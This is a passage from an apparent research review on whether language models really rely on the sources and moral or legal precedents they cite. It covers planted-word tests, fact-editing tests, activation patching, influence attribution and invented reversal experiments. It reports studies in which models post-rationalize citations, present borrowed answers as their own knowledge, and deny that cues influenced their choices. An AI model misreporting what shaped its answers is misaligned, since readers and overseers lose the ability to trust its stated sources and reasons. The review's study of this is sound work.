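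These doubts matter most for the experiment's best result, in which DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, given similar passages, both reached the right verdict in all 13 cases. The models may have learned the law from the guide, or they may have found some of the answers in it. The guide could also have made them more likely to find a violation, since its first paragraph says that the right to assemble "should not be interpreted restrictively". If nearly all 13 cases ended in a violation, that tendency alone would raise accuracy. Using an edition of the guide from before the judgments, and reporting results separately for violations and non-violations, would help distinguish these explanations.

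### A verdict written before its reasons

In every prompt, Raina and colleagues asked for the conclusion first and the legal reasoning second. Language models write from beginning to end, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ran without a separate thinking stage, wrote their reasons after the verdict, and those reasons could not have produced it. The other models could think before answering, but the researchers warn that a model's disclosed reasons may differ from the process that led to its decision. GPT-5.4 did a lot of hidden reasoning, and OpenAI returned at most a brief summary of it.

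The retrieved text affected some verdicts. GPT-4o decided three more cases correctly with similar passages than without them, and the passages were the main difference between the prompts. This comparison measures the effect of all the passages together, so it doesn't show whether any particular case the model cited made a difference, which is the question of citation faithfulness. One of the study's automatic measures is called "faithfulness", but it checks whether the retrieved text supports the model's statements, so it is closer to citation correctness.

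A court's published reasons do not necessarily reveal how its judges decided. Engel and colleagues note that legal realists have long argued that judges often decide on other grounds and add the doctrine afterwards. A model could therefore learn to reproduce the Court's published reasons perfectly without learning how its judges reached their decisions.

### From legal to moral precedents

The Court has the authority to say what the Convention requires, so a system that predicts its rulings is useful to lawyers even when they think a ruling is mistaken. Few moral rulings have that kind of authority. NSPE's board has some over its own code, but Reddit verdicts aren't binding on anyone.

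The way of presenting material carries over more easily. In ethics as in law, grouping past rulings under the questions they help to answer might make them more useful to a model than an ungrouped set of similar texts. In Mara's case, the questions could be whether there was a promise, whether the reason for breaking it was good enough, and whether Mara owed the friend anything in return.

But someone has to choose those questions and the leading rulings. In Strasbourg, the Court developed the test and its Registry selects the cases for the guide. No one does this for broken promises, and Mara's friend might reasonably object that the list leaves out whether Mara could have asked someone else to go to the hospital.

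## Experiments on whether a model used the source it cites

The Strasbourg experiment couldn't show whether any single cited case made a difference. Researchers have developed several ways to test this, but they have tried them only on factual questions, such as who played a film role or when an empire began, so moral verdicts need separate tests. Models have often learned the answers to such factual questions in training, so they can easily cite a source without needing it.

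### Correct citations and faithful citations

A source can support a statement without having influenced it, so a correct citation isn't always a faithful one. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, illustrate the difference with a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany. The passage it cites could relate to that answer in four ways:

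| | The passage influenced the answer | The passage did not influence the answer |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer | The model reads that Berlin is the capital, answers from that passage and cites it | The model has learned the answer in training and cites a passage that happens to agree |
| It does not support the answer | The model reads that Bonn is no longer the capital, concludes that Berlin must be, and cites the passage about Bonn | The model has learned the answer in training and cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin" |

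Both examples on the right are post-rationalization. (Wallat and colleagues use "faithful" more strictly, for citations that are both influential and correct.) In the top row, the model gives the same answer and citation in both cases, so nobody can tell them apart by reading the output. Researchers have to change what the model reads and see how it responds.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

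Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained specifically to answer from sources. They used 1,444 questions from real users and gave the model five retrieved passages for each. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites its sources. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it named Carl Weathers and cited passages 1 and 2.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, here "Carl Weathers", to the end of a passage that the model did not cite for them. In this example, they used a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
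3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the same words. It did, citing passages 1, 2 and 5, where 5 was the one about Nixon.

The Nixon passage contains the actor's name but no information about who played Apollo Creed, and the model had given the same answer without it. The new citation therefore seems to come from matching words. How often this happened depended on where the researchers planted them:

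| Passage that received the words | Tests in which the statement reappeared | Altered passage cited | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for another statement | 525 | 290 | 55% |

This is the source of the study's headline finding that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful. The figure is the share of tests in which the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Still, passages on the same topic naturally share many words, so a model that can be misled by four planted words could make the same mistake with unaltered passages.

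The researchers also checked whether the altered passages still contained the answer. Given only an altered passage, the model reproduced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with at least 30% when it had the passages it first cited. The researchers had expected almost no successes with the altered passages. The model may have produced some of them from memory and others by using the planted name as a hint.

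### A control without planted words

A model might cite a passage for reasons that have nothing to do with the planted words. To allow for this, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control run without them. They then subtracted one rate from the other:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

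The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and required it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most characters.

In one case, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him. Passage 4 summarised an episode of a Batman television series and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the prompt.

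In the main version of the test, the words went into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. Here the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model was set to give the same output for the same prompt, so it again doesn't cite that passage for that sentence. These are the results:

| Question set | Planted passage cited | Control | Attributable rate |
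|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 0 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 0 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 0 of 864 | 2.9% |

The first three sets use passages from Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers, and the experiment can't show which of these differences explains its lower rate.

The control matters more in another version, in which the researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. When they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited the altered passage in 58 of 69 tests on Natural Questions (84%). Without the planted words, it cited the passage in all 69 tests, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited, so the 84% is not evidence of frequent post-rationalization. The attributable rate is 84.1% − 100%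 = −15.9 points. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence gives a more sensible +13.0 points.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a moved citation may not be post-rationalization. They told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the answer's words after the planting, so citing it could count as following instructions. The Ledger example is open to this reading, since a passage about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the answer. The reading is less plausible when the words are planted in a passage retrieved for an unrelated question. The attributable rates in that case were lower, at 2.1% to 10.8%.

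### Why the two studies' rates differ

Both studies used Natural Questions, where the highest rate for Command R+ was 57% and the main rate for Qwen was 14.0%. The tests differed in several ways besides the model, so this difference doesn't show that Qwen cites more faithfully.

Command R+ could cite several passages for one statement, and cited three on average, so it could cite the altered passage along with the others, as it did in the *Rocky* example. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so it could cite the altered passage only in place of the original.

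The studies also differed in which tests they counted. Wallat and colleagues excluded tests in which the original statement did not reappear in the second answer, which removed 226 of the 702 tests on relevant but uncited passages. Counting those tests as cases in which the model ignored the planted words would have made the rate 273/702, or 39%. Khan and Bhuyan counted every test, whether or not the planted words reappeared.

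Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, so the planted text was often the answer itself, such as an actor's name. Khan and Bhuyan's rule of choosing the longest four-word stretch can miss the name. The two teams also used different prompts and search methods. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes to the gap.

### Training on correct answers

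Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to answer better reduces post-rationalization, as it might if post-rationalization were just a sign of a weak model. They used three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had built from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for good outputs, and here the reward depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct.

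None of the agents cited significantly more faithfully than the original model on any of the four question sets. On Natural Questions, their rates of unfaithful citation were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, compared with 14.0% for the original. The only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 points worse than the original's. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

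The likely reason is that training did not penalize the agents for wrong citations. Training a model only to match an ethics board's verdicts would presumably not correct its citations either. However, the agents all received the same five passages in this test. They normally run their own searches, and they might cite differently when they choose what to read.

### Changing the fact in the passages

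A planted phrase can show that a citation follows matching words, but not where the answer came from. The model might have taken its answer about Heath Ledger from passage 1 and then cited the wrong passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested where answers came from. They took a date or other number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked again. The model had relied on the passages if it gave the false number, and on memory if it repeated the original.

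In one experiment, researchers altered passages about the Seljuk Empire to give the year 1866. Qwen2.5-7B still answered that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the altered passages. When they changed the date of the first iPhone, the same model followed the passages and answered "June 29, 1967", so its citation was faithful even though the answer was wrong.

Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). In the four largest of the six models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. A reader therefore couldn't tell the two apart by checking for a citation.

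How often a model relied on memory instead of the passage depended on how implausible the false date was. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects a wildly wrong date is arguably behaving well, so the smallest change gives the fairest estimate. The test is also easy to get wrong. The first version changed the dates in the passages but not in their titles, so it counted a model that read the true date in a title as relying on memory. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

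The usual automatic check on citations, a program that judges whether a passage supports a statement, did no better than chance at telling whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the passages. The passages in Abbas and colleagues' test contradicted the answers from memory, so a better checker should have noticed. They argue that such checks must fail because a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it. This argument applies more clearly to ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so even a perfect check of whether the passage supports the answer could not show whether the model used it.

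### Matching names inside a model

Testing only a model's inputs and outputs can't show how it decides to cite. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studies the internal workings of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In one example, the model was given the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and asked for the capital of Uganda. After writing "Kampala", it could open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. In a second run, the document was about something else, and the model was supposed to answer from memory without a citation.

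They compared the runs using activation patching. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model calculates as it processes each word. The researchers save an activation from one run, insert it at the same place in the other run, and see whether the model's choice changes. It is like moving parts from a working radio to a broken one to find out which part matters. The effect of each swap is

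score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is the strength of the model's preference for a bracket over a full stop. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the swap, the score is (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5. The swapped activation has restored half of the difference.

One important activation was at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but this activation differed depending on whether the document had also mentioned Uganda. Swapping this activation between the runs could restore or remove the citation. The model seems to rely heavily on whether the document and the question share a name. This would also help explain the Ledger example, since the television summary shared "Batman" and "Joker" with the question.

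No single part of the model controls citation, which seems to require several signals at once. Corrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The activation at the answer itself was not among the most influential, which suggests that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites. Consistent with this, amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

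The experiment may exaggerate how shallow the process is. The relevant documents shared a name with the question and the irrelevant ones were random facts, so matching names was enough to tell them apart. A harder test would include documents such as "Uganda borders Kenya", which share the name but don't contain the answer. Van Dort and Heuss also studied only one fairly small model, mostly with a single short document, and did not trace how it produced its answers, so they can't say how far answering and citing overlap.

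### Computing citations from influence

Instead of asking a model what it used, a program can measure which sources affected the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations of sources from the prompt and record how likely the model is to give its original answer each time. They then fit a formula that predicts the result from which sources are present:

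log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … 

Here p is the probability of the original answer, v₁ is 1 if the first source is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and w₁ is that source's influence score. The constant b is the prediction with no sources. The logarithm turns a probability of 95% into 2.94 and 50% into 0.

In an invented example with two passages, the probability of the original answer might change as follows:

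| Passages in the prompt | Only A has the answer | Both have the answer | The model already knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| A | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| B | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| Score for A | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0 |
| Score for B | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |

Each passage's score is the average result with it minus the average result without it. When two passages both contain the answer, removing either one alone doesn't change the result, so a method that removed passages one at a time would give both a score of zero. Testing different combinations of passages avoids this error, which would matter for precedents too because a search often returns several past cases with the same ruling.

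ContextCite also assumes that only a few sources matter, and its fitting method pushes the other scores towards zero. In one example, this let it score 98 sentences with only 32 trial removals. But the model must process the text again for each trial. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces influence through long conversations with AI agents, needed 64 such passes each time it used ContextCite. Methods based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words, needed one pass.

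Other methods need less computation because they use the model's internal calculations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, find the words in an answer whose predictions change most when the documents are present, then trace the change to particular documents. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) removes sources from a set of training examples to learn which parts of the attention mechanism track influence. The method can then score a new answer without more removals, with similar reliability and a fraction of the computation.

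Influence can also serve as a training signal. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a model's citations according to

reward = log p(statement | only the cited text) − log p(statement | everything except the cited text).

The reward is high when the cited text is enough to produce the statement and the rest of the text isn't. Using this reward raised the citation score on a test of long documents from 73.8 to 79.1. The graders judged whether the cited text supported the statement, so the gain is in correctness and doesn't show how much more faithful the citations became.

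The documents a model cites can differ from the ones that influenced its output, even when the citations match the expected evidence. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the documents the test listed as evidence. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. One cited document had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or the set of citations. Some of those seven may have affected only the citations.

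### Sources that repeat what a model knows

The last column of the invented example shows a limit of removal. If the model already knows the answer, a source that supports that answer can score zero. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) studied this by training models on some of the information in the sources and comparing the influence rankings before and after training. For four methods applied to Llama 3 8B, agreement between the rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

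A source can get a low score once the model has learned the same fact. It is fair to call this a failure if the scores are meant to find supporting evidence, because the source still supports the answer. But if they are meant to measure faithfulness, or whether the model actually used the source, the low score may be right, since the model no longer needs it.

A low score also can't prove that the model used its memory, as it could have drawn on either its memory or the passage. Editing a fact in the passage makes the two disagree, and Abbas and colleagues used their edited passages to check other methods. ContextCite scored 0.507 at telling whether an answer came from memory or the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The best methods compared the model's prediction of the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

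Even these mostly detected what the model knew rather than what it used. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the answers, but it followed the passages in 191 of those after the edit. At most 45% of the citations flagged as suspicious were attached to answers from memory, so most of the flags would have been false alarms.

### Teaching models to report what they used

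Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can report what influenced their answers. They gave eleven leading models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to state what their answers relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer no more than once in four tries without it.

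Nine of the eleven models disclosed only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of suggestion, was (71 + 35)/2 = 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 66%.

The researchers then trained four small open models on statements corrected to match the measured influence. The models' balanced accuracy rose to 85–90%. The improvement partly carried over to retrieved text. On passages written to argue for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B improved from 66% to 77–84%, depending on the training run.

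When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy at doing so reached 74% there but remained at 50% in its final statement to the user. A model can therefore mention a source's influence while reasoning and still leave it out of the answer that people read.

Even the improved Qwen3-8B was wrong about which sources it had used in about one in six responses. When it wrongly credited a source, it would nearly always have given the same answer without that source. When it failed to credit one, it usually presented the borrowed answer as its own knowledge. For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the model's statements about its sources by rerunning the model without each source.

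## Testing whether a precedent changed a moral verdict

Rerunning a model without a source, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, works for moral questions as well as factual ones. To find out whether the birthday case affected the verdict, researchers can change the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. They don't need to know whether Mara did wrong. Choosing what to change is harder, because a past case can influence a model through its facts or its ruling. Models also vary their verdicts for no visible reason, so a different verdict may not be due to the change in the prompt.

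### Four comparisons and a repeat

Suppose that a model reads the birthday, airport and drill cases as exemplars, decides that Mara did nothing wrong, and cites the birthday case. Researchers can compare this verdict with the verdicts from four altered prompts:

1. No precedents. The model judges Mara's case alone. A different verdict suggests that the retrieved cases mattered as a group.
2. The cited precedent removed. The airport and drill cases stay. A different verdict suggests that the model needed the birthday case, given the others.
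3. An irrelevant precedent in its place. The new case has the same ruling but unrelated facts, such as a neighbour who returned a drill a day late and did nothing wrong. The number of cases and the mix of rulings stay the same, so a different verdict suggests that the facts of the birthday case mattered.
4. The ruling reversed. The birthday case stays, but its ruling now reads "wrong". A different verdict suggests that the model responds to the ruling.

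Removing a precedent and reversing it test different things. A model that would have cleared Mara without the birthday ruling may still switch to "wrong" when that ruling is reversed. The switch shows that the ruling can change the model's verdict, but not that the original verdict depended on it.

When researchers reverse a ruling that comes with reasons, as the engineering board's do, they also have to rewrite the reasons, or the case will contradict itself. Some reversed rulings are so implausible that a sensible model would reject them. Most people would not blame a guest for cancelling when their child broke an arm, so a model that ignores a reversed ruling blaming the guest may still have relied on the original one.

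Researchers also need to run the unchanged prompt again. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts.

### How often verdicts change anyway

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models each judge 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole three times. Depending on the model, verdicts varied between runs for 4% to 13% of the posts. Edits that shouldn't matter, such as dropping a sentence or changing the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as repetition alone. Retelling the same conflict from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

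The instructions mattered even more. In a sample that gave extra weight to rare verdicts, two structured prompts produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. The prompts differed in where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict. A test of precedents should therefore keep everything else in the prompt fixed, which is difficult when the comparison has no precedents. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues dealt with this by adding a condition in which the model searched for past cases and the search returned none.

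A model's average answers vary less between repeated runs than its individual verdicts do. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, repeated large sets of forced moral choices and found that the share of answers for each option moved by only 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points on average, since random changes in opposite directions tend to cancel out. Individual verdicts on close calls are much less stable. When Yao and colleagues repeated DeepSeek's decisions on borderline requests with the same past cases, 14.7% changed.

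### An invented test on 200 cases

In this invented experiment, a model judges 200 moral cases as "wrong" or "not wrong". For each one, it reads five past cases and cites one whose ruling matches its verdict. Researchers then run the unchanged prompt and the four altered prompts once each, and count the verdicts that differ from the original verdict. In 150 of the cases, at least one of the other four precedents has the same ruling as the cited one, and in the remaining 50, none does.

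| Prompt | Changed verdicts, all 200 | Another precedent has the same ruling (150) | No other precedent has it (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, run again | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| No precedents | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| Cited precedent removed | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Irrelevant precedent, same ruling | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Ruling reversed | 64 | 42 | 22 |

Running the same 200 cases again without alteration changed 12 verdicts, so an alteration with no effect should also change about 12. Removing all the precedents changed 50, or 38 more. The precedents therefore seem to have affected the verdict in at least 19% of the cases (38/200).

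Removing only the cited precedent changed 20 verdicts, 8 more than changed in the repeat run, but the difference could be due to chance. Suppose that 5 verdicts changed in both runs, 15 only after the removal, and 7 only in the repeat. If the removal had no effect, each of the 22 verdicts that changed in just one run would be equally likely to have changed in either run. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would then occur 13% of the time.

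The last two columns are more informative. Where another precedent had the same ruling, removal changed no more verdicts than repetition did. Where the cited precedent was alone, removal changed 11 of 50 verdicts and repetition changed 3. But replacing the precedent with an irrelevant case that had the same ruling changed only 4. If that pattern held in a larger test, it would mean that almost any case with that ruling would have had the same effect. The citation would then mislead readers, who would assume that the model had relied on the precedent's resemblance to the case being decided.

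Reversing the ruling changed 64 verdicts. The cited precedents look very influential if we consider only that figure, but almost irrelevant if we consider only the removal figure.

One run per prompt takes the least compute, but ten runs would reveal smaller effects. Suppose the model clears Mara in nine of ten runs with the birthday case and in six of ten without it. The most common verdict is the same, but the precedent may have made it more likely. A gap of that size in a single case could easily be luck, but an average gap of that size across 200 cases would be unlikely to be.

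### Why an unchanged verdict proves little

A verdict often has several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The model might clear Mara because of the birthday case, because of another retrieved case about an emergency, or because it learned in training that emergencies excuse broken promises. If researchers remove one of these reasons, the others still support the verdict, so an unchanged verdict doesn't show that the model ignored the reason they removed. Similarly, a judge who cites two precedents might well have reached the same result with either one, but that wouldn't mean the judge had ignored both.

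Researchers can check for overlap among the precedents by removing every case that shares the cited ruling, or by removing random combinations of cases, as ContextCite does. Overlap with what the model learned in training is harder to check for. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes the same difficulty with written reasoning. When models already strongly favoured an answer, they mostly gave it with or without reasoning, so the lack of change was poor evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

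For this reason, close calls are the best place to look for an effect. Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek past cases based on a different request and switched their decisions from "deny" to "approve". Approval rose by 13.1 points on requests where DeepSeek had wavered without precedents, but didn't rise on those it had always denied. (The estimate for requests it had always approved was 9.8 points, with a margin of error that included zero.)

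Yao and colleagues found that a precedent's facts and its ruling can push DeepSeek's verdict in opposite directions, which can hide the precedent's influence. Three past cases that deserved approval lowered the model's approval rate by 22 points when their decisions were left out, but by only 11 points when each was marked "approve". If the decisions had had twice the effect, they would have cancelled out the effect of the facts, and a test that only removed the cases would have found no change.

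Before concluding that a precedent had no effect, researchers should check that their test can detect one. They could change a detail that ought to matter, such as deleting the father's fall from Mara's story. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) added morally relevant details to dilemmas, such as making the person in danger a relative instead of a stranger. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule, and a survey of 132 people found shifts of 8 to 12 points. A test that misses effects of this size is too weak to show that a precedent did nothing.

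### Selecting binding precedents with the rulings hidden

In a system with binding precedents, the selected rulings determine the verdict, so researchers can often calculate the effect of leaving one out. In the invented gaming forum, for example, Chen and Zhang's method removes the comment if the model selects the giveaway, sidebar and stream cases. The comment would stay up if the giveaway case were left out, but leaving out the stream case would not change the verdict.

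This shows that the selected cases produced the verdict, but not why the model selected them. The selection prompt includes each past ruling, so a model that already leans towards removal can pick cases that support removal. Researchers can test for this by running the selection step once with the rulings shown and once with them hidden. They also need to have the model judge each comment without precedents, to see which verdict it already leans towards.

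Here are invented results for 200 comments with 15 retrieved cases each:

| | Marked relevant, ruling agrees with the model's opinion | Marked relevant, ruling disagrees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings shown | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Rulings hidden | 50% | 44% | 6 points |

The 6-point gap isn't suspicious in itself, because similar comments tend to deserve similar rulings. The other 14 points appear only when the model can see the rulings, as we would expect if it were choosing cases to suit its opinion.

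Hiding the rulings may not be enough, since a model can guess that a moderator removed an obvious advertisement. The researchers therefore change a past case's ruling from "remove" to "keep", leave its facts the same, and check whether the model still marks the case as relevant.

Some sensitivity to the ruling is legitimate. Courts look at what an earlier court decided when they consider whether a precedent applies, because the decision helps to show which facts counted. Similarly, a moderator's removal of the comment about a livestream suggests that this forum objects to self-promotion. A shift in the selections towards the model's own opinion would be worrying. It would also be worth checking how often the final vote matches the moderators' decisions under each condition, because there is little reason to show the rulings if hiding them doesn't reduce accuracy.

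No published study appears to have hidden or reversed the rulings while a model selected precedents. Yao and colleagues came closest. In one test, they showed models the facts of past cases without the rulings. In another, they had a model decide past cases again without seeing the stored rulings. The model did not choose which cases to use in either test.

### From random labels to reversed rulings

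No study seems to have run all four comparisons on retrieved moral or legal precedents. Most related research is about exemplars in simpler tasks, such as sorting positive reviews from negative ones, where each exemplar has a label instead of a ruling.

Early results suggested that the labels on exemplars hardly mattered. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models exemplars with random labels, and performance typically fell by no more than 5 points. The exemplars seemed to help mainly by showing the models the kind of text to expect, the possible answers and the format.

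Wrong labels do matter when an exemplar closely matches the new text. *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) included an exemplar identical to the new text but with the wrong label. One model repeated the wrong label 73.9% of the time and another 81.7%. Random labels also did more damage when the exemplars were the nearest matches to the new text than when they were chosen at random. Precedent retrieval deliberately looks for near matches, so wrong rulings should matter more there than the first results implied.

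Larger models followed reversed labels more readily. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), reversing every label in the prompt's examples cut the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model was mostly following the reversed labels. Small models and models with extra training in following instructions largely kept to what they had learned in training.

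*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested a more recent small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on film reviews. The model scored 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight reversed ones, so it neither ignored the reversed labels nor consistently followed them.

Exemplars can mislead a model much more when they all have the same label. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six small models eight such exemplars, and none scored above 12% on texts that needed the other label. Qwen3-8B scored 42% when seven of the eight exemplars had the misleading label, and 0% when all eight did. These models had not been trained as chatbots, and the effect was weaker in a chat model given its usual prompt format. Still, unanimous sets would be common in a Reddit case base, where most verdicts clear the poster. Reversing one ruling in such a set could have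 an unusually large effect because it would introduce the only example of the other verdict.

Exemplars also influence models' moral choices. Blandfort and colleagues asked models which of two groups of people to save, after showing them three exemplars that favoured one group even though it was smaller. They then repeated the test with exemplars that favoured the other group. Letting the models reason before answering more than tripled the exemplars' influence, both here and on a test of social stereotypes. Judging by their written reasoning, the models seem to have taken the exemplars as clues to a hidden rule.

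Yao and colleagues found the opposite with DeepSeek. When the model reasoned before answering, the effect of switching the recorded decisions fell from 55.1 points to 37.5. This may be because they also supplied a written policy, which gave the model something besides the past cases to reason from.

### Tests with legal precedents

Posner and Saran (2025) ran the closest study to a reversal test in law, reported in *Judge AI*. They gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges, and varied whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. That consistency strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. Because the experimenters supplied the precedent, the result shows that legal precedent can influence a model but doesn't test whether a model's citations to retrieved cases are faithful.

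In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tried a form of replacement. They had models read an excerpt from an American judgment and choose which of five statements of law completed it. When the researchers changed the name of the precedent in the excerpt to "Doe v. Roe", the models chose a different statement in 0% to 21.7% of cases, depending on the model.

This is weak evidence that the models ignored the precedent, because only its name changed, and Sadhu and colleagues point out that the rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the right answer. It is equally weak evidence that the name mattered, because any change in wording might alter some verdicts. On a different task, about human rights cases, rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts, and the researchers didn't run that check on the American cases. They also found a precedent's name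 to replace in only 24 cases.

*Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024), an older study, tested classifiers trained on past cases, without retrieval. It compared each past case's influence on a prediction with the precedents in the real judgment. Even where the classifiers predicted the outcome correctly, the overall correlations were only 0.14 to 0.18. A model can therefore agree with a court without relying on the same cases.

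### Whether stated moral reasons match the verdicts

These tests are needed partly because models' moral explanations are not generally reliable. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including one about a broken promise. AI graders using a psychologist's six-stage scale of moral development placed 86% of the explanations in the top two stages, where people appeal to abstract principles. Only about 20% of people typically reason that way. The explanations scored almost equally high on every dilemma, and some models gave a high-stage justification for a choice that the graders associated with a lower stage.

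That mismatch suggests that the lofty language is partly habit. But it doesn't prove that the explanations are unfaithful, because an abstract principle such as human dignity can support either side of a dilemma, and the researchers didn't test whether altering the reasons changed the choices.

Explanations also seem to change more easily than verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five models with and without a thinking stage. The models changed between 1% and 9% of their verdicts, and every model changed the ethical theory it gave as its basis more often than its verdict. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in 6% of cases and its theory in 11%. Some of the difference may be chance, since a model can switch among several theories but only between two verdicts.

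Asking a model what influenced it is not a safe substitute for testing. Blandfort and colleagues studied cues that had pushed models' choices in the opposite direction to the one intended. In 78% of these trials, the models identified the cue when asked afterwards but denied that it had affected them. Most of the trials came from GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek usually admitted the effect. Some of the denials were also true. If a cue changes 20 choices in 100, the other 80 would have been the same without it, and a model is right to deny being influenced in those.

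The clearest evidence of unprompted rationalization comes from factual questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no to the first question. It usually answered no to the second as well, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. GPT-4o mini systematically contradicted itself in this way on 13.5% of pairs, compared with only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking stage. The models may simply have recalled different facts in response to different wordings, but the researchers also found signs of the bias inside a model before it began to reason.

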